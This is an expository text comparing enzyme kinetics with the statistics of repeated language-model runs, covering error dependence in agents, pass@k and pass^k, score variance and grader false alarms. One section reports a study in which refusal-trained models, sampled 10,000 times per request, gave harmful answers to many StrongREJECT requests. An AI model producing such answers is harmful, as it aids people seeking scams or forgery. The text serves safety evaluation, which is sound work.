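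Unlike an enzyme molecule, a prompt has no memory. Each run starts from the same text, and the outcome of the last run does not affect it. The counterpart of an enzyme's waiting time is the number of runs from one failure to the next. This number follows a geometric distribution, the whole-number version of the exponential. If a prompt fails 1% of the time, failures are 100 runs apart on average, and 500 successes in a row do not make a failure more likely on the next run. The randomness parameter for these gaps is 0.99, close to the value of 1 for an enzyme molecule with a steady rate and one slow step.

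Real test runs can depend on one another if, for example, a network fault spoils several that started together. Ruiqi Zhao looked for this in METR's records by comparing runs that started close together with runs on the same task from different times. The estimated extra correlation between runs that started together was −0.04 in one data release and 0.01 in the other, so there was no sign of dependence. But the check was weak, detecting dependence only 5% to 13% of the time in simulations with a true extra correlation of 0.1.

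### One long conversation or agent run

Within a conversation or an agent run, the software feeds the model's earlier output back to it as part of the input. This text persists from one step to the next, much as an enzyme molecule's shape persists between turnovers. An early mistake therefore stays in the input and can influence everything that follows.

Without this dependence, an agent would have the same chance of failing for each minute that a human would need for the task, however far it had come. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents behave this way. Such an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, so if it succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, it succeeds on a quarter of two-hour tasks. This simple rule fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve.

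In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested for memory directly by planting errors. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. On each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first turn. The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured the model's accuracy on turn 100.

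The models became less accurate as the experimenters planted more errors in the history. The experimenters counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the drop doesn't just reflect earlier mistakes carried into later totals. They call the effect self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Because the experimenters controlled the errors, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between neighbouring waiting times.

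In Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, earlier errors did not make later errors more likely, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models did not refer to their earlier answers in their reasoning, which may be why. Many current models reason before they answer, so earlier errors may affect them less on tasks like this one.

Some errors persist without making new ones more likely. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a list of records without reasoning first. For each record, it had to write a running count, add two numbers and say whether the record's code had appeared before. Around step 100, Serval raised the count in the model's latest answer by 10. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number. When Serval put a reminder of the correct count before each later message,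 all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. The wrong count showed no sign of fading without the reminder, whereas memory in one cholesterol oxidase molecule faded with a time constant of 1.6 turnovers.

Serval also found that the model's rate of first errors in recognising repeated codes rose during the run, from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. This resembles dynamic disorder, but part of the increase came from the task. The harder codes, which had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, could only come up late. For codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 after. False alarms did increase, from 1 to 39, perhaps because there were more old codes to confuse with new ones. An enzyme repeats the same reaction on every turnover, whereas the steps of a long run can become harder.

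Errors can also depend on one another within a single long answer. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeat simple operations many times, such as replacing letters or adding integers. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, the chance of a flawless answer would fall exponentially with length. It fell faster than that, and the group rejected the hypothesis of independent errors for every model and task they studied.

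### Errors in realistic conversations and tasks

Ordinary conversations are less controlled than these experiments. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. Performance was 39% lower on average when a user revealed the details of a task over several messages than when the first message contained them all. According to the breakdown in *SeDT* (2026), performance in the best conversations fell by 16%, while the gap between the best and worst conversations about the same task grew by 112%.

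Researchers disagree about why models perform worse in multi-turn conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that deleting the model's earlier answers from the conversation restored part of the lost performance, which suggests those answers had been misleading it. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss to a mismatch between what users mean and what the model understands. Both explanations could be partly right, since deleting the answers did not restore all of the performance.

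For agents, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,794 runs of seven models from 2025 on command-line tasks. Human annotators, working from drafts by a language model, marked the error that decided the outcome of each of the 1,184 failed runs. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, and visible signs of trouble appeared around step 16. In one run, a GPT-5 agent's command to enter a directory failed silently at step 2. The agent then built a whole website in the wrong place and saw no error message until step 23.

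In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered. Successful and failed runs contained warning signs about equally often, but agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. The annotators knew how each run had ended, which may have led them to overestimate how decisive some errors were.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the median run, the original error came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. All 95 runs failed, so these figures alone can't show that agents ignore evidence more often in failed runs than in successful ones. The comparison by Zhao, Li and colleagues is stronger evidence for that.

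### Changing error rates or a mixture of tasks?

Single-molecule experimenters had to separate lasting differences between molecules from changes within one molecule, and the same problem arises with AI agents. After Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate, later analyses, including one by Ord, concluded that the rate falls as a task goes on. Ruiqi Zhao shows that the curves in these analyses cannot support that conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern.

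In an invented example, half of an agent's tasks carry a 10% risk of failure for each hour of human work, and the other half carry a 50% risk. The agent succeeds on 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. The apparent risk falls from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, although each task's hourly risk is constant. The agent mostly fails the hard tasks early, so the easy ones make up a growing share of the successes.

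Repeated runs help reveal the mixture. In the example, two runs on the same two-hour task both succeed 36% of the time. If all two-hour tasks were equally hard, the figure would be 28%, which is 53% squared. Zhao applied a more general version of this comparison to METR's records. For five leading models in the older data release, the estimates ruled out a constant or falling average failure rate, under assumptions that the data cannot confirm. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When only tasks that people had been timed on were included, the estimates did not rule out a constant or falling rate for any of ten leading models.

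Even a clear result would have two possible explanations. The risk of failure may rise during a run, as it would if errors led to more errors, or longer tasks may be harder per minute of human work. To distinguish between these, testers would have to cut the same task to several lengths and run each version repeatedly.

### Can one molecule stand for all the others?

A system is ergodic if a long record of one member gives the same averages as a snapshot of the whole population. Each member must visit every state found in the population and spend time in each in proportion to how common that state is in the population. *Fluctuating Enzymes* (Min, English and colleagues, 2005) uses this equivalence to explain why single-molecule and bulk measurements of β-galactosidase agree. Within one molecule's record, the fastest and slowest rates over blocks of 50 turnovers differed more than tenfold,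 yet all the molecules behaved similarly under the same conditions. Most of the measurable fluctuations lasted less than ten seconds, so a record of several minutes covers many of them.

Ergodicity holds only approximately for this enzyme, because the lasting differences between molecules that Rissin and colleagues measured would not average out in a two-minute recording. They might average out in a longer one if slow molecules eventually became fast.

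Prompts cannot change places in this way, because random sampling changes the model's output but not the prompt. In the invented benchmark of four prompts, the model passed 40% of its runs on prompt D and 80% of its runs overall. If 40% is the true pass rate for D, more runs on D would keep the measured rate near 40% rather than move it toward 80%.

The choice between repeating one prompt and running many different prompts matters most when failures are concentrated in a few prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 fails half the time and the rest never fail. A tester who picks one prompt at random and runs it 10,000 times has a 99.9% chance of seeing no failures. A tester who runs 10,000 different prompts once each should see about five, but would need to run each prompt repeatedly to tell whether a few prompts fail often or many fail rarely.

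A long agent run may not represent other runs on the same prompt either. Once the GPT-5 agent had committed to the wrong directory, its next steps mostly extended that mistake. A longer record of that run would have contained little about what happens when the agent starts in the right directory.

### Logged outputs and rare failures

A bulk assay never records single turnovers, so biochemists needed new instruments to see them. Benchmark software usually saves every output, so researchers can often go back to the detail that averaging removes. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs of 58 failed runs by one agent system and found that a content filter had crashed the system in 26 of them. The surrounding software had then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset's labels named a responsible agent and step for each failure, so they could not represent this.

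The fluctuations in enzymes are also large and common. In their longest β-galactosidase records, English and colleagues observed about 20,000 turnovers, with a rate that varied by about 40% of its mean. If a prompt fails once in 10,000 runs, 20,000 runs would contain about two failures, too few to measure the failure probability precisely or to check whether failures cluster.

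## How can two models with the same score fail in different ways?

Two models can fail equally often but differ in how their failures are spread across prompts. In a hypothetical example, model A has a 1% chance of failing on every run, whatever the prompt, while model B always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest. Both average 99%. A user who gets a bad answer from model A will almost certainly get a good one by running the same prompt again, but a user who does this with model B will get another bad answer.

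On a benchmark of 1,000 prompts with one run each, a tester would expect about ten failures from either model. A single failed run looks the same whether the prompt always fails or fails once in a hundred times, so the tester can't distinguish the models from the pass/fail results alone. A tester who read the failed prompts might notice something they had in common, such as a request to convert dates.

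Ten runs per prompt make the difference obvious. The table gives the expected number of prompts, rounded, for each count of failures.

| Failures in ten runs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 904 | 990 |
| 1 | 91 | 0 |
| 2 to 9 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

Model A passes all ten runs on 90.4% of prompts (0.99^10), while model B does so on 99%. Each model fails about 100 of its 10,000 runs, so both have a benchmark score of 99%.

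### What a given number of runs can reveal

Let q be the probability that a model fails a given prompt, which can vary between prompts. If each prompt is run once, a randomly chosen prompt fails with probability equal to the average of q. Nothing else about q affects the results, so we can estimate only this average from them, however many prompts the benchmark contains.

If each prompt is run twice, a prompt with failure probability q fails both times with probability q². The share of prompts that fail twice therefore estimates the average of q². Statisticians call the average of q its first moment, the average of q² its second moment, and so on. The second moment is 0.0001 for model A and 0.01 for model B, so about one prompt in 10,000 would fail twice with model A, compared with about one in 100 with model B.

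The same reasoning shows that n runs per prompt determine the first n moments. For any j up to n, j randomly chosen runs of a prompt all fail with probability q^j, and averaging this over the prompts gives the jth moment.

It also works in the other direction, because n runs determine nothing beyond those moments. The probability of exactly c failures in n runs is

(number of ways to choose c runs from n) × q^c × (1 − q)^(n − c)

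This expression expands to a polynomial in q with no power higher than q^n, so its average over the prompts depends only on the first n moments of q. A benchmark with n runs per prompt therefore cannot distinguish two models that share those moments, even with a million prompts. A bulk enzyme assay has much the same limitation as a benchmark with one run per prompt, because its rate gives only the mean waiting time.

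Two runs per prompt are enough to identify models A and B because, among models with an average failure probability of 1%, A has the lowest possible second moment and B the highest. Models in between are harder to separate. Suppose that, out of 3,000 prompts, model C fails half the time on 60 and never on the rest. Model D always fails on 10, fails a quarter of the time on 80 and never fails on the rest. Both score 99%. With two runs per prompt, both models fail twice on 15 prompts and once on 30, on average. With ten runs, model D fails every time on its 10 worst prompts, while model C has only about a 6% chance of failing every time on at least one prompt.

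Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove this limit and calculate how much it matters. They used a public dataset with 10,000 runs on each of 128 mathematics problems to work out what a tester could infer about Llama-3-70B from only 16 runs per problem. Even with an unlimited supply of similar problems, the average chance of failing 1,000 times in a row could lie between 0.003% and 7.6%. With 64 runs per problem, the range narrowed to between 3.1% and 3.2%. Adding problems makes the estimates of the known moments more precise, but estimating further moments requires more runs per problem.

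Testers can estimate what they haven't measured by assuming that the probabilities follow a smooth curve, but a rare hard case may not fit the curve. Singh and Singh fitted such a curve to results from 64 runs on each of 127 school mathematics problems. Based on the curve, the average chance of failing 1,000 times in a row was 0.001%. Based on the full records, it was about 0.2%, nearly all of it from one problem that the model solved in only 13 of 10,000 runs. The model solved every other problem more than 20% of the time.

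Treating observed failure rates as the true probabilities is also risky. In the table above, model A's prompts seem to fall into groups with failure rates of 0%, 10% and higher, although every prompt has the same 1% chance of failing. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) studies the equivalent problem of estimating how bias varies across many coins from a few tosses of each. With enough coins, the error of its moment-based method shrinks in proportion to the number of tosses per coin. According to *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (2024), the error from using the observed rates directly shrinks only with the square root of that number, so four times as many tosses would halve the error instead of quartering it.

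### Two sources of variation in a score

A score would come out differently if the testers had chosen other prompts, and also if they had run the same prompts again. The sizes of these two effects follow from a short calculation. Let p be a prompt's pass probability, which is 1 − q. After n runs, the observed pass rate equals p plus some noise with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The noise averages zero whatever the value of p, so it is uncorrelated with p and the two variances add. Averaging over M independently chosen prompts divides the sum by M:

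variance of the score = [variance of p + (average of p(1 − p)) / n] / M

The first term comes from differences between prompts and the second from noise between runs. Miller (2024) recommends this decomposition for testing language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The square root of the variance is the standard error, roughly how far a measured score typically lies from the true average.

With one run per prompt, the variance between runs and the variance between prompts always add up to the same total for a given average score, so models A and B both have a standard error of 0.31 percentage points on 1,000 prompts. Ten runs per prompt reduce this to 0.10 points for model A, because all its variation is between runs. The error for model B stays at 0.31 points, because repeating the same prompts gives no information about prompts outside the benchmark.

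Miller works through a case between these extremes, in which p is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance between prompts is then 1/12 and the average variance between runs is 1/6. Compared with one run per prompt, two runs cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the noise. Suppose the same model answers true-or-false questions at temperature zero. It now always gives the answer it previously gave more often, so a question it got right 60% of the time always passes and one it got right 40% of the time always fails. The noise between runs disappears, but the variance between prompts triples to 1/4, making the model more like model B.

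Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, observed a similar exchange in real models. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, most of the noise came from differences between runs at a temperature of 0.8 and from differences between questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. These figures describe the difference in score between two models that answered the same questions. Models of similar ability tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the variation between questions cancels in the subtraction. Across most of the benchmarks Wang studied, noise between runs was the larger part of what remained, so repeated runs can make comparisons between models considerably more precise.

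Milletarì and Kundu reach the same variance formula through coarse-graining. They use methods from statistical physics to track the variance as they average first the runs on each task and then the tasks in a scenario. They draw their comparison with physical systems in general and do not discuss enzymes.

Milletarì and Kundu also show that treating repeated runs as separate tasks understates the uncertainty in a score. They simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, drawing the pass probabilities evenly from 0 to 1. The average pass rate was 48.25%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave the same average but a standard error of 2.5 points, about 2.9 times too small. The 95% confidence interval shrank from roughly 34–63% to 43–53%. Adding runs makes the mistake worse, because the incorrect standard error keeps falling towards zero although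 there are still only 20 tasks.

If only those 20 tasks matter, differences between tasks add no uncertainty, and the noise between runs gives a standard error of 2.0 points, so the figure of 2.5 is wrong here too.

### Passing at least once and passing every time

Testers use two common statistics, pass@k and pass^k, to distinguish models like A and B from repeated runs. If a single run on a prompt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds, or 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, or p^k. Testers then average either statistic over the prompts.

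Pass@k and pass^k rank models A and B in opposite orders. At k = 10, pass@k is almost exactly 100% for model A and 99% for model B, while pass^k is 90.4% for A and 99% for B. Pass@k is useful when someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, as with code that has automatic tests, while pass^k is useful when every attempt has to succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of agents that deal with simulated customers, introduced pass^k for tasks such as customer service.

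For rare failures, the useful quantity is often 1 − pass^k, the chance of at least one failure in k runs. Someone who sends the same randomly chosen prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing model A fail at least once. With model B the chance stays at 1%, but anyone who finds one of the bad prompts can make it fail every time.

To estimate these quantities, testers usually make n runs per prompt, with n at least as large as k. If c of the runs passed, the estimates for that prompt are

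pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and it is zero when k is larger than n. Singh and Singh credit the first formula to a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues on models that write code. The second comes from *τ-bench*.

Suppose a prompt passed 6 of 10 runs and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three runs. Four of these groups contain only failures and 20 contain only passes, so pass@3 is 116/120, or 96.7%, and pass^3 is 20/120, or 16.7%. Each group is a sample of three independent runs, so the estimates are unbiased, meaning they are correct on average over many repetitions of the test.

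A simpler estimate of pass^3 is the cube of the observed pass rate, 0.6³ = 21.6%. Milletarì and Kundu show that this method overestimates pass^3 on average. It is equivalent to drawing three runs with replacement, so a single passing run can be counted two or three times.

Testers also have to calculate pass^k for each prompt before averaging. Raising the overall score to the power k treats every model as if it were model A. At k = 10, this gives 90.4% for both models, but the correct figure for model B is 99%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when runs share a condition that affects their chance of success, such as the difficulty of the task, pass^k can only be higher than this calculation gives. A large gap is therefore a sign that prompts differ widely in success rate.

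The average of p^k over prompts, pass^k, is the kth moment of the pass probability. A tester with n runs per prompt could report pass^1 to pass^n, and these n numbers would contain all the information in the pass counts about how the probabilities are distributed. They would still not identify which prompts fail, because both pass@k and pass^k are averages over prompts. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) describes pass@k as "ensemble-averaged", a term from bulk measurement.

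### Two real models with nearly equal scores

Real models can differ almost as much as the invented ones. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunding an order or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted every task 20 times. The main grader was a program that compared the final database state with the correct one.

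GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had average pass rates less than one percentage point apart, well within the margin of error. But the two models had very different numbers of tasks in each group.

| Model | Average pass rate | Passed no runs | Passed some runs | Passed all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |

GPT-6 Astra resembles model B, with most tasks at one extreme or the other. Kimi-K3 is closer to model A and succeeded at least once on 94% of tasks, compared with 71% for GPT-6 Astra. A business that could check the results and retry would get more tasks done with Kimi-K3. A business that needed the same result every time could use GPT-6 Astra for the tasks it had passed consistently and give the rest to people.

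Some of the consistency in these figures may be luck, since a model with a 95% chance of passing a task would still pass all 20 runs 36% of the time. Factors outside the models may also explain some of the inconsistency. A second model played the customer and could word its messages differently on each run, and Li and colleagues counted technical errors as failures.

The published pass^20 figures, 46.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.6% for Kimi-K3, are slightly too high on average because they use the simpler method. With 20 runs, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks the model passed in every run, which is 45.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 13.4% for Kimi-K3. Li and colleagues preferred the simpler method because the unbiased one scores a task as zero unless the model passes it at least k times, which makes weaker models hard to compare.

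### A higher average with losses on some tasks

Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b on the same 507 tasks before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards the model for successful attempts. In the banking scenario, 28 of the 104 tasks got worse although the average rose. The counts for all five scenarios add up to 291 tasks on which the pass rate rose, 126 on which it fell and 90 on which it stayed the same.

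Milletarì and Kundu conclude that the training mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. The average pass rate clearly improved. Estimates of pass^k rose more noticeably than pass@5 and pass@20, where the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Some of the 28 declines in banking are probably noise. Suppose the training had no effect on a task with a pass probability of 50%, and testers ran the task 20 times before and 20 times after. The pass rate would still fall by chance 44% of the time. A change on such a task would have to be at least about 31 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

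This kind of test found 46 significant changes in banking, counting both gains and losses. A few of these may be false alarms, since 104 tests at the 95% level would produce about five significant results even if the training had changed nothing.

The test is also unreliable for pass rates near 0% or 100%. It estimates noise from the observed pass rate, so if all 20 runs fail, the estimate is zero. Going from no passes in 20 runs to four would count as a significant improvement. But if the model had not changed and four of the 40 runs passed, all four would be in the same set of 20 about 11% of the time.

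A change that is not significant may still be real, because 20 runs can easily miss a drop of 10 or 20 points. *Optimal Estimation of Change in a Population of Parameters* (2019) treats a version of this problem in which each coin's bias may change between two sets of tosses. It estimates the distribution of the changes across the coins without identifying which coins changed. A similar calculation could estimate how many banking tasks really got worse. To find out which ones, testers would have to run the 28 tasks many more times on both versions of the model. They would need to exclude the original runs from the new comparison, because they picked these tasks for their poor results, some of which were probably bad luck.

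## What do repeated runs of the same prompt reveal?

Twenty runs of a prompt have only a 2% chance of including a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs. Testers have to run each prompt thousands of times to find failures that rare by repetition. Angell, Singhal and colleagues did this with harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). Four of their five models refused nearly every request in a single run, but over 10,000 runs, those four gave a harmful answer at least once to between 18% and 74% of the requests.

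### Ten thousand answers to each request

The 313 requests came from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests a model should refuse, such as writing an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. Angell and colleagues tested five small open models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests, and used no jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals). Each model responded to every request once at temperature zero, also called greedy decoding, and 10,000 times at temperature 1.

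That is more than three million sampled answers per model, too many for people to read, so a small language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The group counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful. When asked how to make a fake passport, for example, Llama-3.1-8B refused in one run. In another, it warned that this was illegal and then listed general steps "for educational purposes", which scored 0.75.

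The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy run | 10,000 runs at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 runs, not the share of answers that were harmful. The column's share can only grow as testers add runs. If all the requests had the same failure probability, an average of 1.3 harmful answers per 10,000 runs would produce the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. If the requests differ, the true average is higher.

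In a smaller test that ran each of 100 requests 100 times, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests. If every request had failed at the same rate of 1.3 times in 10,000 runs, the figure would have been about 1%. Some requests therefore fail fairly often, while many others fail only once in thousands of runs.

This variation can change which model looks safer. In the 100-run test, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 17% of requests and Llama-3.1-8B to 11%. With only 100 requests, that gap could be chance, but Angell and colleagues found the same order on the full set up to about 1,000 runs. Beyond that, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to more requests, so it would be the less safe model against someone who can ask thousands of times.

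Even 10,000 runs give only a rough estimate of a rare failure's rate. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 5 to 18 per 10,000.

### More runs or a higher temperature?

The table's two columns differ in temperature as well as number of runs. Greedy decoding gives nearly the same answer each time, so some of the increase could have come from switching to random sampling.

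The 100-run test helps separate the two effects, assuming it also used temperature 1. A single run cannot, on average, produce harmful answers to more requests than 100 runs do. At temperature 1, one run of Llama-3.1-8B would therefore give harmful answers to at most about 11% of requests, so the additional runs account for at least 63 points of the 72-point rise. By the same calculation, they account for at least 47 of 62 points for Qwen2.5-7B and at least 22 of 26 for Phi-4. These figures are approximate because the smaller test used only 100 of the requests.

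Broadwater measured the effect of temperature directly in another small model, Gemma-3N-E4B, by running each prompt 100 times at several settings. The average failure rate was 5.5% at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. The prompts and the definition of failure were different, but the results also suggest that temperature alone has a modest effect on the average.

Randomness still matters for finding rare failures. If every run gives the same answer, 10,000 runs contain no more information than one.

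### False alarms in ten thousand runs

When real failures are this rare, a grader's mistakes can outnumber them. If a grader wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, then 63% of prompts on which the model never fails would still show at least one "failure" in 10,000 runs (1 − 0.9999^10,000). The table shows how this share depends on the grader and the number of runs.

| Safe answers wrongly flagged | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
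|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Most of a grader's flags may be false even when a model sometimes fails. If the true failure rate is one in 100,000, a million runs contain about ten harmful answers. A grader that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 adds about 100 false alarms, so about 91% of its flags are wrong. Single-enzyme researchers had a similar problem when their software counted one noisy flash of light as several turnovers.

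The percentages depend on a language-model grader, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such graders make mistakes. But their results limit how much of the effect false alarms could explain. The same grader flagged none of Olmo-3-7B's answers to 82% of the requests as harmful, even after 10,000 runs on each. If it misjudged safe answers from every model equally often, false alarms would affect at most about 18% of requests for any model. Llama-3.1-8B would then still have given a truly harmful answer to at least 56% of requests.

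That assumption may be wrong, because models word their refusals differently. A grader is more likely to misjudge an answer that refuses and then discusses the subject at length than a one-line refusal. The argument also doesn't support the figure for Olmo-3-7B, which could come entirely from a grader wrongly flagging two safe answers in 100,000. Graders can also miss harmful answers, which would make the true shares higher than reported.

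### How to check a grader

Testers commonly check an automatic grader by comparing its verdicts with human verdicts on a sample of outputs. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of how robots behave around people in everyday situations, the grader matched the majority of three human annotators on about 90% of the sampled items, and the annotators agreed with one another about as often. The grader also reproduced all of its earlier outcomes when the developers reran it on 273 test episodes.

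This is a reasonable check for a benchmark whose scores vary by tens of percentage points, but it cannot show whether false alarms are rarer than one in 10,000. To establish that with 95% confidence, people would have to examine about 30,000 safe answers and find none the grader had wrongly flagged. Reproducing the same outcomes doesn't help, because a grader can make the same mistake every time.

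Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four annotators rated 168 AI-generated images, and pairs of them gave the same rating only 58% of the time on average. The automatic grader agreed with individual annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. The paper concludes that replacing the grader with a fifth person would not make the ratings more reliable.

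People can find rare failures more efficiently by reading flagged answers than by reading a random sample. If a grader flags 300 answers out of three million, a person can read all 300 and discard the false alarms. Missed failures are harder to find because they are scattered among the other 2,999,700 answers. If the person also reads 3,000 of those and finds one harmful answer, it would represent about 1,000 missed failures in the full set, but an estimate based on one example is very uncertain.

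*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* used a version of this approach. For each method it compared, annotators rated equal numbers of images from each level of the automatic score, including the uncommon levels. The analysis then weighted each image by how many others it represented. Without the weights, a sample with extra flagged answers would make failures look much more common than they are.

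Testers can also require several flags before they count a prompt as unsafe. If a grader wrongly flags one in 10,000 safe answers, a safe prompt has only a 0.4% chance of getting five or more flags in 10,000 runs. This rule would miss many prompts that actually fail once or twice in 10,000 runs. It also works poorly if false alarms cluster on particular prompts, for example because even a good answer has to mention something dangerous. A second grader could recheck the flagged answers, but this only helps if it makes different mistakes from the first.

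### Failures on a small share of prompts

Broadwater used fewer runs than Angell and colleagues but studied failures that were much more common. The roughly 225 prompts, five from each risk category, came from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. To imitate an ordinary benchmark, Broadwater first ran each prompt three times at temperature zero. The longer test used 100 runs at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

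In the three-run test, 14.4% of runs failed, but 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures. If every pair had the same 14.4% chance of failing on each run, only about 63% would have had none. Pairs with at least one failure failed in an average of 2.4 of their three runs.

One model failed on 31.9% of its runs, about three times the rate of the others. Roughly two-thirds of its prompts had no failures, so it must have failed on almost every run of the rest. Sampling at temperature zero partly explains this, because repeated runs of the same prompt then tend to all pass or all fail.

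Models with similar scores on the short test had failure rates on the longer test that differed by up to a factor of two, and their ranking changed. On some prompts, a model refused in some runs and complied in others. But Broadwater notes that the comparison is not exact, because the short test gave half marks for some answers and the longer one counted failures. The longer test also included higher temperatures.

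Broadwater reports that the estimated failure probabilities rose as the number of runs increased, and concludes that short tests systematically underestimate risk. But more runs should not raise an average failure rate. Suppose a prompt fails 5% of the time. Three runs will show no failures in 86% of tests, but in the other 14% the observed rate will be at least 33%, so the average over many tests is still 5%. The share of prompts with at least one failure does rise with more runs, but any rise in the average must have come from chance or from other differences between the tests.

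A grader that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would hardly affect failure rates of this size. Larger errors could distort comparisons if they affected one model more than another. If two models each failed 5% of the time and the grader wrongly flagged another 5% of one model's answers, that model would appear twice as unsafe. Some of the failures were incoherent rather than harmful, so the rates do not measure harm alone.

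Failures are also concentrated in particular coding tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks, in two sessions. The agent never solved 83 of them, always solved 10 and sometimes solved the other 35. If every task had been equally hard, it would have failed all eight runs on only about 23. The number of successes per task correlated at 0.92 between sessions, so the differences between tasks persisted, much as static disorder does in enzymes.

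### Do more capable agents behave more consistently?

The results above all come from small or older models. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark in which agents browse the web and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

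They defined twelve metrics in four groups. The consistency metrics measure whether an agent gets the same result on every run, takes the same kinds of action, takes them in the same order, and uses similar amounts of time and money. The robustness metrics measure how well it copes with technical faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions. The three predictability metrics compare the agent's stated confidence with its actual results. The two safety metrics measure how often it breaks rules and how serious the violations are. The researchers left the safety metrics out of the overall score so that averaging would not hide rare, serious violations.

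The formula for consistency of results is

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeeded. Five successes in five runs give a value of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The expression equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), so it is a rescaled version of the noise between runs that contributes to the uncertainty of a benchmark score.

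Using only five runs makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 but would average 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure and often split more unevenly than three to two. The metric is also insensitive to rare failures. Model A from the earlier example, whose failures are spread evenly over all prompts, would average 0.97, close to model B's perfect score.

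Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often failed on tasks they had solved in another run. Accuracy had risen substantially, but the newest models were not reliably more consistent across both benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. Over 24 months of releases, the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness, improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA.

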